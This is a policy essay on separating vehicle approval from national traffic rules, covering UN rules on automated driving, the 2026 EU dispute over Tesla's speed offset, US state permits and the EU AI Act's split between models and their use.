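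Even if a rule saves lives, shared approval may not be the reason. Japan, for example, could have required the same seat belts without recognising anyone's approval. To credit shared approval, a researcher would need to show that it led countries to adopt good rules earlier or spread safer cars faster. There is some evidence for this on pollution. Freund and Oliver cite work by Perkins and Neumayer, who found that smaller and developing countries with export-oriented car industries tended to have stricter emission rules. No comparable study of road deaths seems to exist, although one would be possible because countries joined the treaty, or began applying particular Regulations, on different dates.

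There also seems to be no study of the effects of sharing approvals while keeping national rules on use. Almost every member of the treaty does this, so there is no obvious group to compare them with. The closest evidence is the result for left-driving and right-driving countries. Choosing a side of the road is a national traffic rule, and it appears to have cancelled the treaty's benefit to trade. But unlike a speed limit or a driving-licence requirement, this rule forces manufacturers to build a different car, so the result can't be extended to most rules on use.

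## What changes when software does the driving?

Traffic rules apply to drivers, and the police can fine a driver who breaks them. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them, but they could not issue a fine because the car had no driver. Since July 2026 California has let police send the company a notice of the violation.

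An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while it is switched on, so its maker has to build in the local traffic rules that a human driver would otherwise be responsible for following. The authority that approves the system has to judge whether the maker has succeeded.

### Traffic law as part of the product

Suppose the Dutch authority, RDW, approves a driverless taxi and the manufacturer ships it to Japan. Japanese law requires drivers to stop before railway crossings even when no train is coming, which Dutch law does not. A Dutch tourist driving in Japan can learn this rule, but the taxi will stop only if its software is programmed to. Somebody should check that it does before it carries passengers. RDW has no special knowledge of Japanese crossings. Japan's authorities do, but if Japan applies the relevant UN Regulation, it has agreed to accept the Dutch certificate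 without further tests.

Rules also vary within countries. Drivers may turn right at a red light in most of the United States but generally not in New York City. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026), a paper on turning traffic law into software requirements, adds that speed limits change from city to city and that many rules apply only in particular situations. It proposes using large language models to work out from the legal text what a vehicle must do in each situation. Chinese experts' method for testing compliance with traffic rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*, divides driving into 12 core tasks and applies 398 criteria in simulation, at closed test sites and on real roads. The traffic conventions keep national rules fairly similar, so a maker selling in many countries would not need 398 new criteria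 for each, but it would have to find every difference.

Some traffic rules are hard to write as criteria. For example, drivers must slow down in bad weather, but people disagree about how much. Careful drivers also sometimes break rules, such as by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van, and a police officer or a court can excuse that afterwards. With an automated driving system, the maker and the approval authority have to decide beforehand whether the car may do it.

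Enforcing traffic law can also require new equipment on the car. In October 2026 Japan proposed technical requirements for a lamp that shows when software is driving, partly to help with enforcement. About 70% of people surveyed in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany wanted some outward sign that software is driving, according to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs.

Earlier UN Regulations avoided most of these difficulties by keeping a human driver. A driver control assistance system (DCAS) steers and controls speed while the driver stays responsible. According to the DCAS rules published on EUR-Lex, such a system might not fully comply with every country's traffic rules, but the driver's continued involvement makes up for this.

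UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car until they signal the person in the driving seat to take over. When that happens, any screen the driver was using for something else must switch off. But each country decides how drivers may behave while the system is on, according to a copy of the regulation's introduction on Lexploria. One authority can therefore approve the screen's cut-off for every country applying the regulation, while each country decides whether drivers may watch a film. This works because the car still has a driver to whom the national rule can apply.

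### The rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted two texts on automated driving: Global Technical Regulation No. 26 under the 1998 Agreement and draft UN Regulation No. 185 under the 1958 Agreement. Officials drafted them together so that countries with type approval and countries with self-certification could use much the same requirements.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 in March that the drafts relied less on pass/fail tests than on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service. This is a big change from approving brakes, which either pass a test or fail it.

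A safety management system is a company's procedures for finding and reducing risks, from designing the vehicle to running it on the road. The draft Global Technical Regulation requires periodic internal and external audits of these procedures, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley.

The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. The maker of the Dutch taxi might claim that it will not hit a pedestrian on an unlit crossing, explain how its sensors and braking prevent this, and attach the test results. The maker must also define the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, including the area, road types, speed limits, weather and light. A taxi designed for dry city streets below 50 km/h needs no evidence about motorways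 in snow.

The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation matters most for rare events, such as a child running out from behind a parked car, because too few of them occur during road testing. The maker must therefore show that its simulator is credible and explain the simulator's limits. The authority can ask for demonstrations, audits or additional tests.

Once the vehicles are on the road, the maker must monitor them, investigate safety problems and report those problems to the authorities. Each vehicle must carry a data recorder, and investigators must be able to read the data in a standard format.

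All this evidence has to show that the ADS drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The rules describe good driving in general terms. For example, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and the system must try to make an unavoidable crash less severe. Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance thresholds and prescribes no particular technology.

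Regulators had good reasons to require a safety case. Any fixed list of test situations would leave out most of what happens on a road, and makers could tune their software to the list, as Volkswagen did with its emissions test. But a safety case is harder for a foreign authority to check than a headlamp. A laboratory in Osaka can measure a Dutch-approved lamp again, whereas two competent authorities could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the remaining risk is reasonable. Under mutual recognition, Japan would have to accept the Dutch authority's judgement of that risk as well as its measurements.

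WP.29's specialist group on automated vehicles, GRVA, is trying to make these judgements more consistent. It has drafted a guidance document with examples of how to interpret each requirement, which WP.29 may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GRVA also set up workshops, running until November 2028, where authorities can compare their practice. In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed mismatches in No. 185, where a requirement has no provision for assessing it or an assessment has no matching requirement.

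Another group will revise the technical rules themselves, with proposals due by January 2029. Its work includes "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from recognising objects to choosing a manoeuvre. Japan has warned that it is hard to see how such a system reaches its decisions or to find the cause of an accident. It is also harder to verify that the system obeys traffic law. With conventional software, an engineer may be able to point to the code that handles a Japanese railway crossing, but with a trained model the only evidence might be how it behaves at crossings.

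The drafters also faced questions that are only partly technical. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed that the rules count animals as road users. Some of the other experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group put the matter off. A society might normally leave drivers and courts to decide how much risk a car should impose on its passengers to spare a dog. The drafters now have to decide this for every country that applies the approval rule, or leave it to manufacturers.

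### When the rules take effect

UN News reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave the same estimate on 8 July. The estimate was wrong for UN Regulation No. 185.

The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the parties to the 1958 Agreement on 30 July and gave them the usual six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth object, the Regulation will be adopted on about 30 January 2027 and, under the terms of the notice, enter into force the same day. As of early December 2026, no authority can grant an approval under it. The parties are unlikely to block it, because the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan all support it.

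The Global Technical Regulation had no such waiting period, but each country still has to adopt it into national law. A country that decides it can't must explain why to WP.29 in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator. China had already told GRVA in January that its national regulation was based on the draft but had more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

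### Who checks compliance with foreign traffic law?

Under the new rules, manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and trials on public roads to show that their systems comply with traffic rules. In the Japanese example, the manufacturer must show RDW that the taxi obeys Japanese law.

At GRVA's January 2026 meeting, Switzerland asked whether "receiving" authorities, those of countries that must accept an approval, would also have the powers that the draft UN Regulation gives to approval authorities. The United Kingdom's representative replied that only the authority granting the approval would have them. On that reading, Japan has no right under the Regulation to examine the taxi before sale, even on questions of Japanese law, which it knows best.

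Regulators had already faced this problem with lane-keeping systems, which also have to follow local traffic rules. A proposal to amend UN Regulation No. 157, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to assess the traffic rules of every territory where their systems can be switched on. The approving authority would have to notify the receiving authorities at least 30 days before granting approval so they could review the file, and disagreements would go through the dispute procedures of the 1958 Agreement. The associations of carmakers and parts suppliers opposed compulsory notice but were willing to share documents and lists of the territories covered.

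In September 2026 GRVA adopted amendments clarifying the requirements for using lane-keeping systems across several territories, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Whatever their final wording, consulting the receiving country before approval is a good idea. It would give Japan a say on its own traffic law, which it knows best, while leaving RDW to decide on the sensors, and 30 days is a small delay for a product that took years to develop. The drawback for manufacturers is that a receiving authority could use the review to raise every objection it has, including ones unrelated to traffic law.

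The draft guidance on No. 185 deals with national differences more loosely. Manufacturers would explain how they apply the "competent and careful" standard, taking those differences into account, and could choose among different approaches, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Careful driving differs from place to place. A car that waits for a perfectly clear gap may be careful in a Dutch suburb but will hold up traffic in central Naples.

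Another question is whether one authority should accept another's audit of a manufacturer. Carmakers complained in September about a proposal that would require the authority approving a vehicle to also certify the manufacturer's management systems. A company that uses several authorities would then need two or three certificates for the same system. Mutual recognition of safety management systems is on the list of work for the next phase.

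### Who lets the vehicle drive?

A driverless car with a valid approval still needs a legal basis for driving, because both traffic conventions require every moving vehicle to have a driver. Countries in WP.1, the UN forum for road traffic, addressed this by adding Article 34 *bis* to the 1968 Vienna Convention, effective July 2022. The article treats the driver requirement as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system (ADS) that complies with domestic and international technical regulations and with domestic law on operating such vehicles. Its effect is limited to the territory of the country whose rules apply.

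Under the 1958 Agreement, the Dutch certificate for the taxi's driving system will count in every country that applies No. 185. Under Article 34 *bis*, however, the system counts as a driver in the Netherlands only because Dutch law on operation allows it, and that permission does not extend to other countries. A German court would have to look to German law, so the certificate could be valid in both countries while the system is legally a driver only in the Netherlands.

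Japan and the United States belong to the 1949 Geneva convention rather than the 1968 one, so Article 34 *bis* doesn't apply to them. WP.1 also has an expert group drafting a new legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic, but no such instrument appears to be in force yet. Its task is harder than WP.29's because an agreement on use can hardly avoid the question of who faces prosecution when an automated vehicle runs a red light. Vehicle experts can agree on what evidence shows that a system is safe without settling that question.

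The European Union explicitly separated approval from use in its approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to an opening paragraph of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the rules do not affect member states' right to regulate how these vehicles circulate and how safely they operate in traffic and local transport. This clarity is welcome because judges in the Paris case had spent years considering the meaning of "circulation on the road".

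But the original text of this regulation also limits use. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel a predefined route between two fixed points, and automated valet parking. Member states do not have to predefine any areas, routes or car parks, so a government could perhaps keep approved shuttles off its roads by never designating anywhere for them to run. A shuttle manufacturer would surely cite the Swedish jet ski case in response, in which the ban was proportionate only if the authorities opened suitable waters within a reasonable time.

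Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving puts the separation into practice. The federal authority, KBA, grants an operating permit for the vehicle. The authority responsible under state law then approves the area where the vehicle may run, and the vehicle must also be registered. An operator must have a human technical supervisor, who can switch the vehicle off remotely or clear a manoeuvre it proposes. A shuttle company moving from Hamburg to Munich could keep the federal permit but would need a new decision on the operating area. The officials deciding on that area can consider a difficult junction or a school that KBA's engineers have never seen.

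Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is harder to divide into product approval and rules on use. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can travel safely and legally without human control or monitoring, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. Anyone in the driving seat as the "user-in-charge" is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drove but is still responsible for things such as insurance. A journey with no user-in-charge needs a licensed operator. Services that resemble taxis also need the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

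The British authorisation could conflict with mutual recognition. If the UK applies No. 185, it must treat a Dutch approval as proof that the car meets the corresponding British technical requirements. If Britain then assesses whether the car drives safely, the manufacturer can argue that this is further testing, which the 1958 Agreement forbids. The government can answer that it is deciding whether software may legally take the place of a driver on British roads, which the treaty never covered. Both arguments are credible, but an assessment restricted to British traffic law would be much easier to defend than one that re-examined the sensors and braking.

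### The American version

The United States divides the same work between the federal government and the states. NHTSA sets federal standards for vehicles, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. The states license drivers, write traffic law and control who may operate on their roads. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines ten jurisdictions and sorts most of them into three models, based on the rules as they stood in January 2026.

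| Model | Examples | What a company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Georgia, North Carolina | Meet federal standards and state law, register the vehicle and insure it |
| Self-certification | Arizona, Washington | Also file a plan for dealing with the police, certify compliance through an official channel and report on operations |
| Permit | California, Pennsylvania, Texas, District of Columbia | Also obtain a permit or authorisation before operating |

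Permit requirements vary widely. Texas has required a permit for driverless vehicles only since September 2025 and imposes few conditions. The District of Columbia still requires a human safety driver. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. To carry passengers there, a company needs approval from both the Department of Motor Vehicles, which oversees the vehicle and its technology, and the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service.

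The first of California's agencies does much of what an approval authority does in Europe. Federal standards do not specifically cover driverless systems, so a state that wants evidence about the software before the cars are on its roads has to collect it itself. The federal government has mostly acted after something has gone wrong, through crash reports, defect investigations and recalls. American rules on use have expanded to fill a gap in the rules on products, roughly the reverse of what mutual recognition does in Europe.

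How far states may go depends on pre-emption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Under the federal vehicle safety statute, once a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical. The statute also preserves liability under common law, the law that judges have developed through past cases, so a carmaker that meets the federal standard can still be sued. The Supreme Court has twice had to reconcile these provisions.

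In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier sued over injuries from a crash in a 1987 Honda that had a seat belt but no driver's airbag. The federal standard for that year let carmakers choose among several kinds of protection and phase them in. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that federal law pre-empted her claim, because a duty to install airbags would have defeated the regulator's plan for a mix of devices.

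*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) also involved a federal standard that gave manufacturers a choice. Thanh Williamson died in a minivan seat that had only a lap belt, and the standard had allowed either that or a lap-and-shoulder belt. This time the court let the lawsuit go ahead, because the regulator had left the choice open mainly because of cost, and keeping it open was not an important aim of the standard. A federal rule that permits several designs therefore blocks a state claim only if preserving that choice was an important aim of the rule.

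So far, there is little federal law that could pre-empt state rules on driverless cars. NHTSA's guidance is voluntary, and in July 2026 it began collecting comments for an update that may include a chapter on following the laws of several jurisdictions. If NHTSA issued a binding standard for automated driving, manufacturers would probably cite *Geier* and argue that the regulator had deliberately left them free to prove safety in their own way. States would cite *Williamson*. It would be harder to decide what counts as an "aspect of performance", because stopping for a school bus is a traffic rule when a person drives, but when software drives it is also a measure of how well the software performs.

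Adopting the UN text would not settle this quickly. Federal standards must be specific and objective, which the Global Technical Regulation is not, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it into law. In February 2026 Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. Congress would then have to decide where performance ends and traffic law begins, or leave that to the courts again.

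### Should countries harmonise use as well?

When GRVA's draft reached WP.29 in March 2026, the carmakers' association OICA welcomed it and asked for more harmonisation of how people may use automated driving systems (ADS). Companies have an interest in this because an ADS that satisfies one set of technical rules is still subject to a different permit and operating area in each market. In a 2025 industry survey that Ahsan and colleagues cite, more than 93% of chief executives of automated vehicle companies called a federal policy framework the most important step towards safe deployment in the United States.

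Drivers' organisations also want some common rules on use. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, asks regulators to harmonise the role of the "driver" or "fallback user", the person who must take over when the system prompts them. Otherwise, reading email at the wheel could be legal in Belgium but an offence in Germany. The FIA also wants regulators to keep liability clear and not pass it to users while the system is driving. Some jurisdictions, including Arizona and Toronto, now class the system as the legal driver, according to *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026), a survey of automated driving research, but there is no global agreement on liability.

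San Francisco's experience supports the case for local control. In August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. City officials objected, and the fire department had reported robotaxis getting in the way of its crews. In October a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. A federal recall followed in November.

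The people nearest to the streets had seen problems early, and the permit gave regulators a quick way to take the cars off the road. But those regulators worked for the state. San Francisco could not have stopped the cars itself, because local governments in California have very little authority over automated vehicles. Pennsylvania and Texas forbid their cities to regulate them at all. State governments make the same argument against city rules that carmakers make against national rules, that a patchwork of them would make the service impossible to run.

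The case for harmonising rules on use has some force inside a city region, where a taxi might cross four municipal boundaries in one trip. It is weaker between countries. Getting a Japanese operating permit takes money and time, but a robotaxi company needs depots, staff and a local map in Osaka anyway. Privately owned self-driving cars that cross borders are a better reason to harmonise, and they mostly need common definitions of who is driving and what that person may do.

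Countries could also agree on a format for publishing their traffic rules, so that software could read a new speed limit or a street closure without waiting for an engineer to notice it. None of this would require them to agree on the rules themselves. Under the treaties on road signs, countries already agree on what a speed-limit sign looks like while each sets its own limits.

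## What does the dispute over Tesla's driver assistance show?

Tesla sells software that steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and motorways while the driver watches the road. The company called it Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, until October 2026, and now calls it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. It is a driver control assistance system, so the rules for fully automated driving do not apply, and the driver is responsible for any offence. Governments spent much of 2026 arguing about whether the software should be able to break the speed limit, even though it should have been easy for European countries to have one authority approve the software and each country's police deal with the drivers.

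### What the Dutch authority approved

In November 2025 Tesla posted on X that its "main path" into Europe was through RDW, the Dutch approval authority. Tesla expected approval in February, but RDW contradicted this, according to MarkLines' *Tesla says European approval for FSD coming in February, regulator says no*. There is little sign that Tesla chose a lenient authority. RDW also let a later target date of 20 March pass, and granted approval on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. The tests covered over 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads and more than 4,500 track scenarios, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026).

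RDW assessed the system against UN Regulation No. 171, the rule for driver control assistance systems. The version published in the Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), requires the system to check that the driver is paying attention and to stop the car if the driver ignores its warnings. The system must also display the speed limit it has detected and signal when the car exceeds it. Drivers may set their own maximum speed, but the system must not let them set a standing margin above the detected limit (a "default offset").

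Part of what Tesla wanted to sell lay outside these rules. The 2024 text has only a placeholder for rules on manoeuvres that the system starts by itself, such as a lane change the driver did not ask for. The parties have since worked on amendments, but the road safety group ETSC argued in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), a letter to the European Commission, that Tesla's system appeared to go beyond even the next set of amendments.

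RDW therefore had to exempt the system from some requirements. Neither of its two public explanations lists those requirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether the speed function needed an exemption.

### Article 39

Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858 allows exemptions for new technologies or new concepts. The procedure resembles the 1958 Agreement's exemption for new technology, with the same test of equivalent safety and the same provisional approval for one country. Under the EU procedure, however, the European Commission decides whether to authorise a full approval, and it needs the backing of the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, which represents the member states.

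Until the Commission decides, other member states can either accept the provisional approval, by writing to the authority that granted it, or ignore it. A Dutch owner driving to Cologne presumably had to switch the function off at the border.

If the Commission authorises the approval, it becomes valid throughout the EU for at least 36 months. If the Commission refuses, RDW must revoke the approval six months later, but cars built under it before then may still go on sale in the countries that accepted it. The drafters evidently had whole cars in mind, and it is unclear from the article whether Tesla would have to switch off software that customers already use.

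RDW can point to Ford's BlueCruise as a precedent. It notes that Ford obtained an Article 39 approval for the system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

### One country at a time

By 12 June Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had accepted the Dutch approval, and Slovenia followed by September. According to Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, none of the five ran its own tests of the system. However, Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026) mentions a testing programme in Flanders, so Belgium is at least a partial exception. Article 39 obliges RDW to send the other member states a file with its test results, so their officials had more information than the public did. Greece chose a slower route and announced a bill.

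Countries that considered the approval later assessed a modified product. Finland's transport agency, Traficom, recognised the approval on 10 November, after Tesla had changed the system's name and speed settings. Drivers remain liable for speeding fines, and a Traficom specialist quoted in EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) reminded them to know and obey the limit. The agency warned that snow, slush and dirt can interfere with the system, and it wanted customers to have time to learn to use it before the worst of winter.

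Italy became the twelfth country that month. Its deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, had already backed EU-wide approval after talking to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), a Chinese report on the Dutch approval. Support within Italy's government therefore did not start from a test report.

### Whose job is the speed limit?

Tesla's "Speed Offset" originally let drivers set the car to travel at up to 50% above the speed limit it detected, or up to 75 km/h on a street with a 50 km/h limit.

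On 30 April the Swedish Transport Administration, which looks after Sweden's roads, wrote to the EU committee asking for the function to be removed and recommending a vote against the system if it was not. It argued that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" would undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation. Reuters obtained the letter, and Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) carries the Reuters account. A different body, the Swedish Transport Agency, is responsible for Sweden's vote and was still working out its position in June.

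Denmark's road authority responded to the same worry about speeding by saying that the driver has full responsibility and must keep to the limit. An Estonian official acknowledged the concern but gave the same reason for accepting the system. Tesla also tells drivers in its manual not to rely on the system alone for speed limits.

Everyone in this argument agreed that speeding was illegal and that the driver should pay the fine, but they disagreed about whether a product should help the driver speed. Denmark's answer separates approval from use. This is consistent with ordinary practice, since almost any car can exceed the limit and no authority fails it for that. But a driver who speeds in an ordinary car usually does so by pressing the pedal on each road. An offset makes speeding a setting that the car applies on every street until somebody changes it.

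The Danish answer also depends on an attentive driver. Popa reports that NBC News found 43 videos of American Tesla owners asleep or distracted at the wheel, and some owners defeated the cabin camera with sunglasses or a doll's head. RDW says the European software is not comparable with the American version, and European drivers must pass a quiz before they switch it on. Even so, a rule that depends on supervision gets weaker as the software improves and drivers relax. I think most readers of No. 171 would agree that Sweden had the stronger argument, since the regulation's drafters had already ruled out a standing margin above the limit.

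### Thin data and a closed committee

ETSC objected to the procedure as much as to the car. The committee meets in private, and campaigners have no formal way to put questions to it. Under Article 40, an authorisation obliges the Commission to propose matching changes to the UN rule. ETSC concluded that a vote on one manufacturer's exemption, resting on one country's approval, would in effect set European policy on hands-off driving in towns. The vote does decide a lot, but ETSC slightly overstates its effect, because other countries do not have to pass the amendment the Commission proposes.

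ETSC's second complaint was about evidence. It cited research by an American insurers' institute that found little sign that partial automation prevents crashes, and two American federal investigations of Tesla's system, one into cars running red lights and one into its failure to warn drivers when its cameras cannot see properly. In March 2026 American crash investigators had linked two fatal crashes to drivers' overreliance on assistance, though those crashes involved Ford's BlueCruise. Europe has no equivalent body to investigate such crashes, as ETSC (2026) told transport ministers in June.

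RDW defended itself after a debate in the Dutch parliament on 16 June. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs by RDW and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW's data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics and checked how Tesla had collected them. RDW also required Tesla to report every month instead of once a year. RDW said that since the approval, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

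A clean record over 24 million kilometres is weak evidence that the system is safe. The Netherlands has very roughly five road deaths per billion kilometres driven, so ordinary driving over that distance would lead to about 0.1 deaths. A system much safer than a human driver could have a clean record, but so could one several times more dangerous. RDW also does not define a "relevant" incident.

RDW's main comparison also has a problem. It compared data from recent Teslas without the system with data from test vehicles that had it, and people who know they are in a test probably supervise more carefully than a customer does after six months of uneventful commuting. ETSC had specifically asked RDW about overreliance over weeks and months. RDW's wording has since become more cautious. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but after the June debate it said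 only that the system was "at least as safe as" them.

Tesla's crash figures are also in dispute. According to ETSC, Reuters reported on 15 June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that experts who examined Tesla's method for Reuters found no evidence in the company's own study for its claim that the system saves lives. RDW says it did not rely on the manufacturer alone. That may well be true, but the assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so nobody outside government can check it.

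### The German price

The committee discussed the Dutch request in May and again later without voting. Germany had not recognised the approval, and in September its transport ministry negotiated with Tesla directly. They agreed that the system could exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%, and Tesla offered to drop the name Full Self-Driving, which the ministry considered misleading. The introduction to No. 171 gives such views some weight by advising against marketing terms that national authorities have deemed misleading. In October the minister, Steffen Bilger, promised to push for EU-wide approval.

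Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla then renamed the system in Europe but kept the old name in the United States. On 3 November RDW approved the lower margin, which now also returns to zero each time the car starts. On a 50 km/h street, drivers can select at most 55 km/h. Jakobi (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that Tesla also tightened its monitoring of drivers, who must hold the wheel above 130 km/h.

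France moved last. Its transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, had rejected the system in July, and in September France said it would run its own tests. On 4 December Tabarot announced that France would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla’s Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). His ministry asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the rollout in France.

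The voting rule explains why Germany could demand something in return for its vote. Approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention therefore counts the same as a vote against. Any 13 states can block a proposal, and the 13 smallest have only about a tenth of the population. States with more than 35% of the population can also block it, provided there are at least four of them.

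Germany has roughly 19% of the EU's population, France 15%, Italy 13%, Spain 11% and Poland 8%. Germany and France together fall just short of a blocking minority, but with Sweden and Finland, which had also raised concerns about speeding, they reach about 37%. Winning over more small countries would not have let Tesla overcome opposition from those four.

According to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026), the twelve states that have recognised the approval hold about 28.7% of the EU's population, and Italy accounts for nearly half of that. If they all vote in favour along with Germany and France, Tesla would have 14 states and between 62% and 63% of the population. It would need one more state, and Spain, Poland or Romania would be enough. Sweden would bring the total to almost exactly the required 65%. Recognition does not guarantee a vote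 in favour, since Estonia had not decided how it would vote when it recognised the approval.

The next meeting is on 15 December, and its agenda lists the Dutch request "with possible vote". The Commission has moved the date twice. According to Jakobi, it also wrote that everyone involved still thought technical changes were needed to resolve safety concerns, and the committee could postpone the decision to 2027. Musk told shareholders on 3 December that he expected approval within the month.

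### A traffic rule inside the product

Every country in the dispute already had speed limits. Their disagreement ended in a change to the software because the software itself would have broken those limits. When a product carries out the conduct that a traffic rule governs, a government that cares about the rule has a reason to prefer building it into the product over fining drivers.

This disadvantaged countries that were content with the old arrangement. Denmark had accepted a car that could go 50% over the speed limit and relied on its police to enforce the limit. The car can now go only 10% over, a figure negotiated in Berlin. Few people will object to that change, but the same bargaining could produce a result that Denmark minded more. RDW decided that its approval did not need amending and informed the nine other countries that had accepted it by then, so none of them had to decide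 again.

No. 171 already requires the system to respect the maximum speed limit of the country it is driving in, so the software has to detect which country that is. Tesla could instead have disabled the offset in Sweden and left it on in Denmark, and each country would have kept its own approach to speeding under a single approval. This works for any use rule that a developer can turn into a setting, and it might work for an AI model that one country allows to advise patients on its own and another does not. It works less well for a rule such as "supervise the system properly", which depends on what the user does.

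Countries have decided separately on recognition, some quickly and some on plainly political grounds, because Article 39 imposes no duty until the EU has voted. A favourable vote would require all 27 member states to recognise the approval. The Commission would then have to take its amendment to Geneva, where Britain and Japan have asked for a pause in the work on No. 171.

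## Where do AI laws already separate the model from its use?

Tesla's driver assistance falls under rules written for cars. Most other AI products fall under newer laws, several of which already treat the company that makes a model separately from the people who use it.

### One European office for the models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes models, the trained software, from systems, the products people use, such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. Developers, which the Act calls "providers", must publish a summary of the training data for every general-purpose model. They must also document how they trained and tested the model and give technical information to companies that build on it, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of models with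 systemic risk, open-source or not, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce these duties. A national authority can ask the Office to act on a model but cannot act itself. A developer therefore can't seek out a lenient national authority, and no government has to trust another country to judge its own large employer, as Germany had to trust Italy with Fiat.

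However, developers release models on their own judgement, without advance approval from the AI Office, which checks them afterwards. This is closer to American self-certification of cars than to type approval. The Office can demand information, test a model, order changes and, as a last resort, take it off the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

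The rules on use mostly concern "high-risk" systems. Many systems are classed this way because of their use, such as marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. In the European Commission's example of a CV-screening tool, the developer is the provider and the deployer might be a bank. The bank must follow the tool's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, and keep its logs. National authorities generally supervise deployers.

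A hospital that sets up a general chatbot to sort emergency patients by urgency becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under amendments that EU legislators passed in July 2026, the chatbot's maker must give the hospital its technical documents, tell it about known failures and let it test the system. But if the maker had clearly specified, for example in its terms, that nobody was to turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, it has none of these duties, and the hospital may have to prove without its help that the software is safe.

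The text of the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also makes the AI Office exclusively responsible for supervising an AI system when the same company makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. There are exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. A bank that only uses ChatGPT remains under its national authority.

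A national authority that suspects OpenAI of breaking the rules can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. Vehicle law gave Germany six months when another country questioned cars that Germany had approved. The Office will also have to arrange pre-sale tests for any of these systems that are high-risk and need an outside assessment. This comes close to type approval by a single European authority, but few chatbots are likely to need the tests.

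The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including most police use of live facial recognition |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
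| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material |
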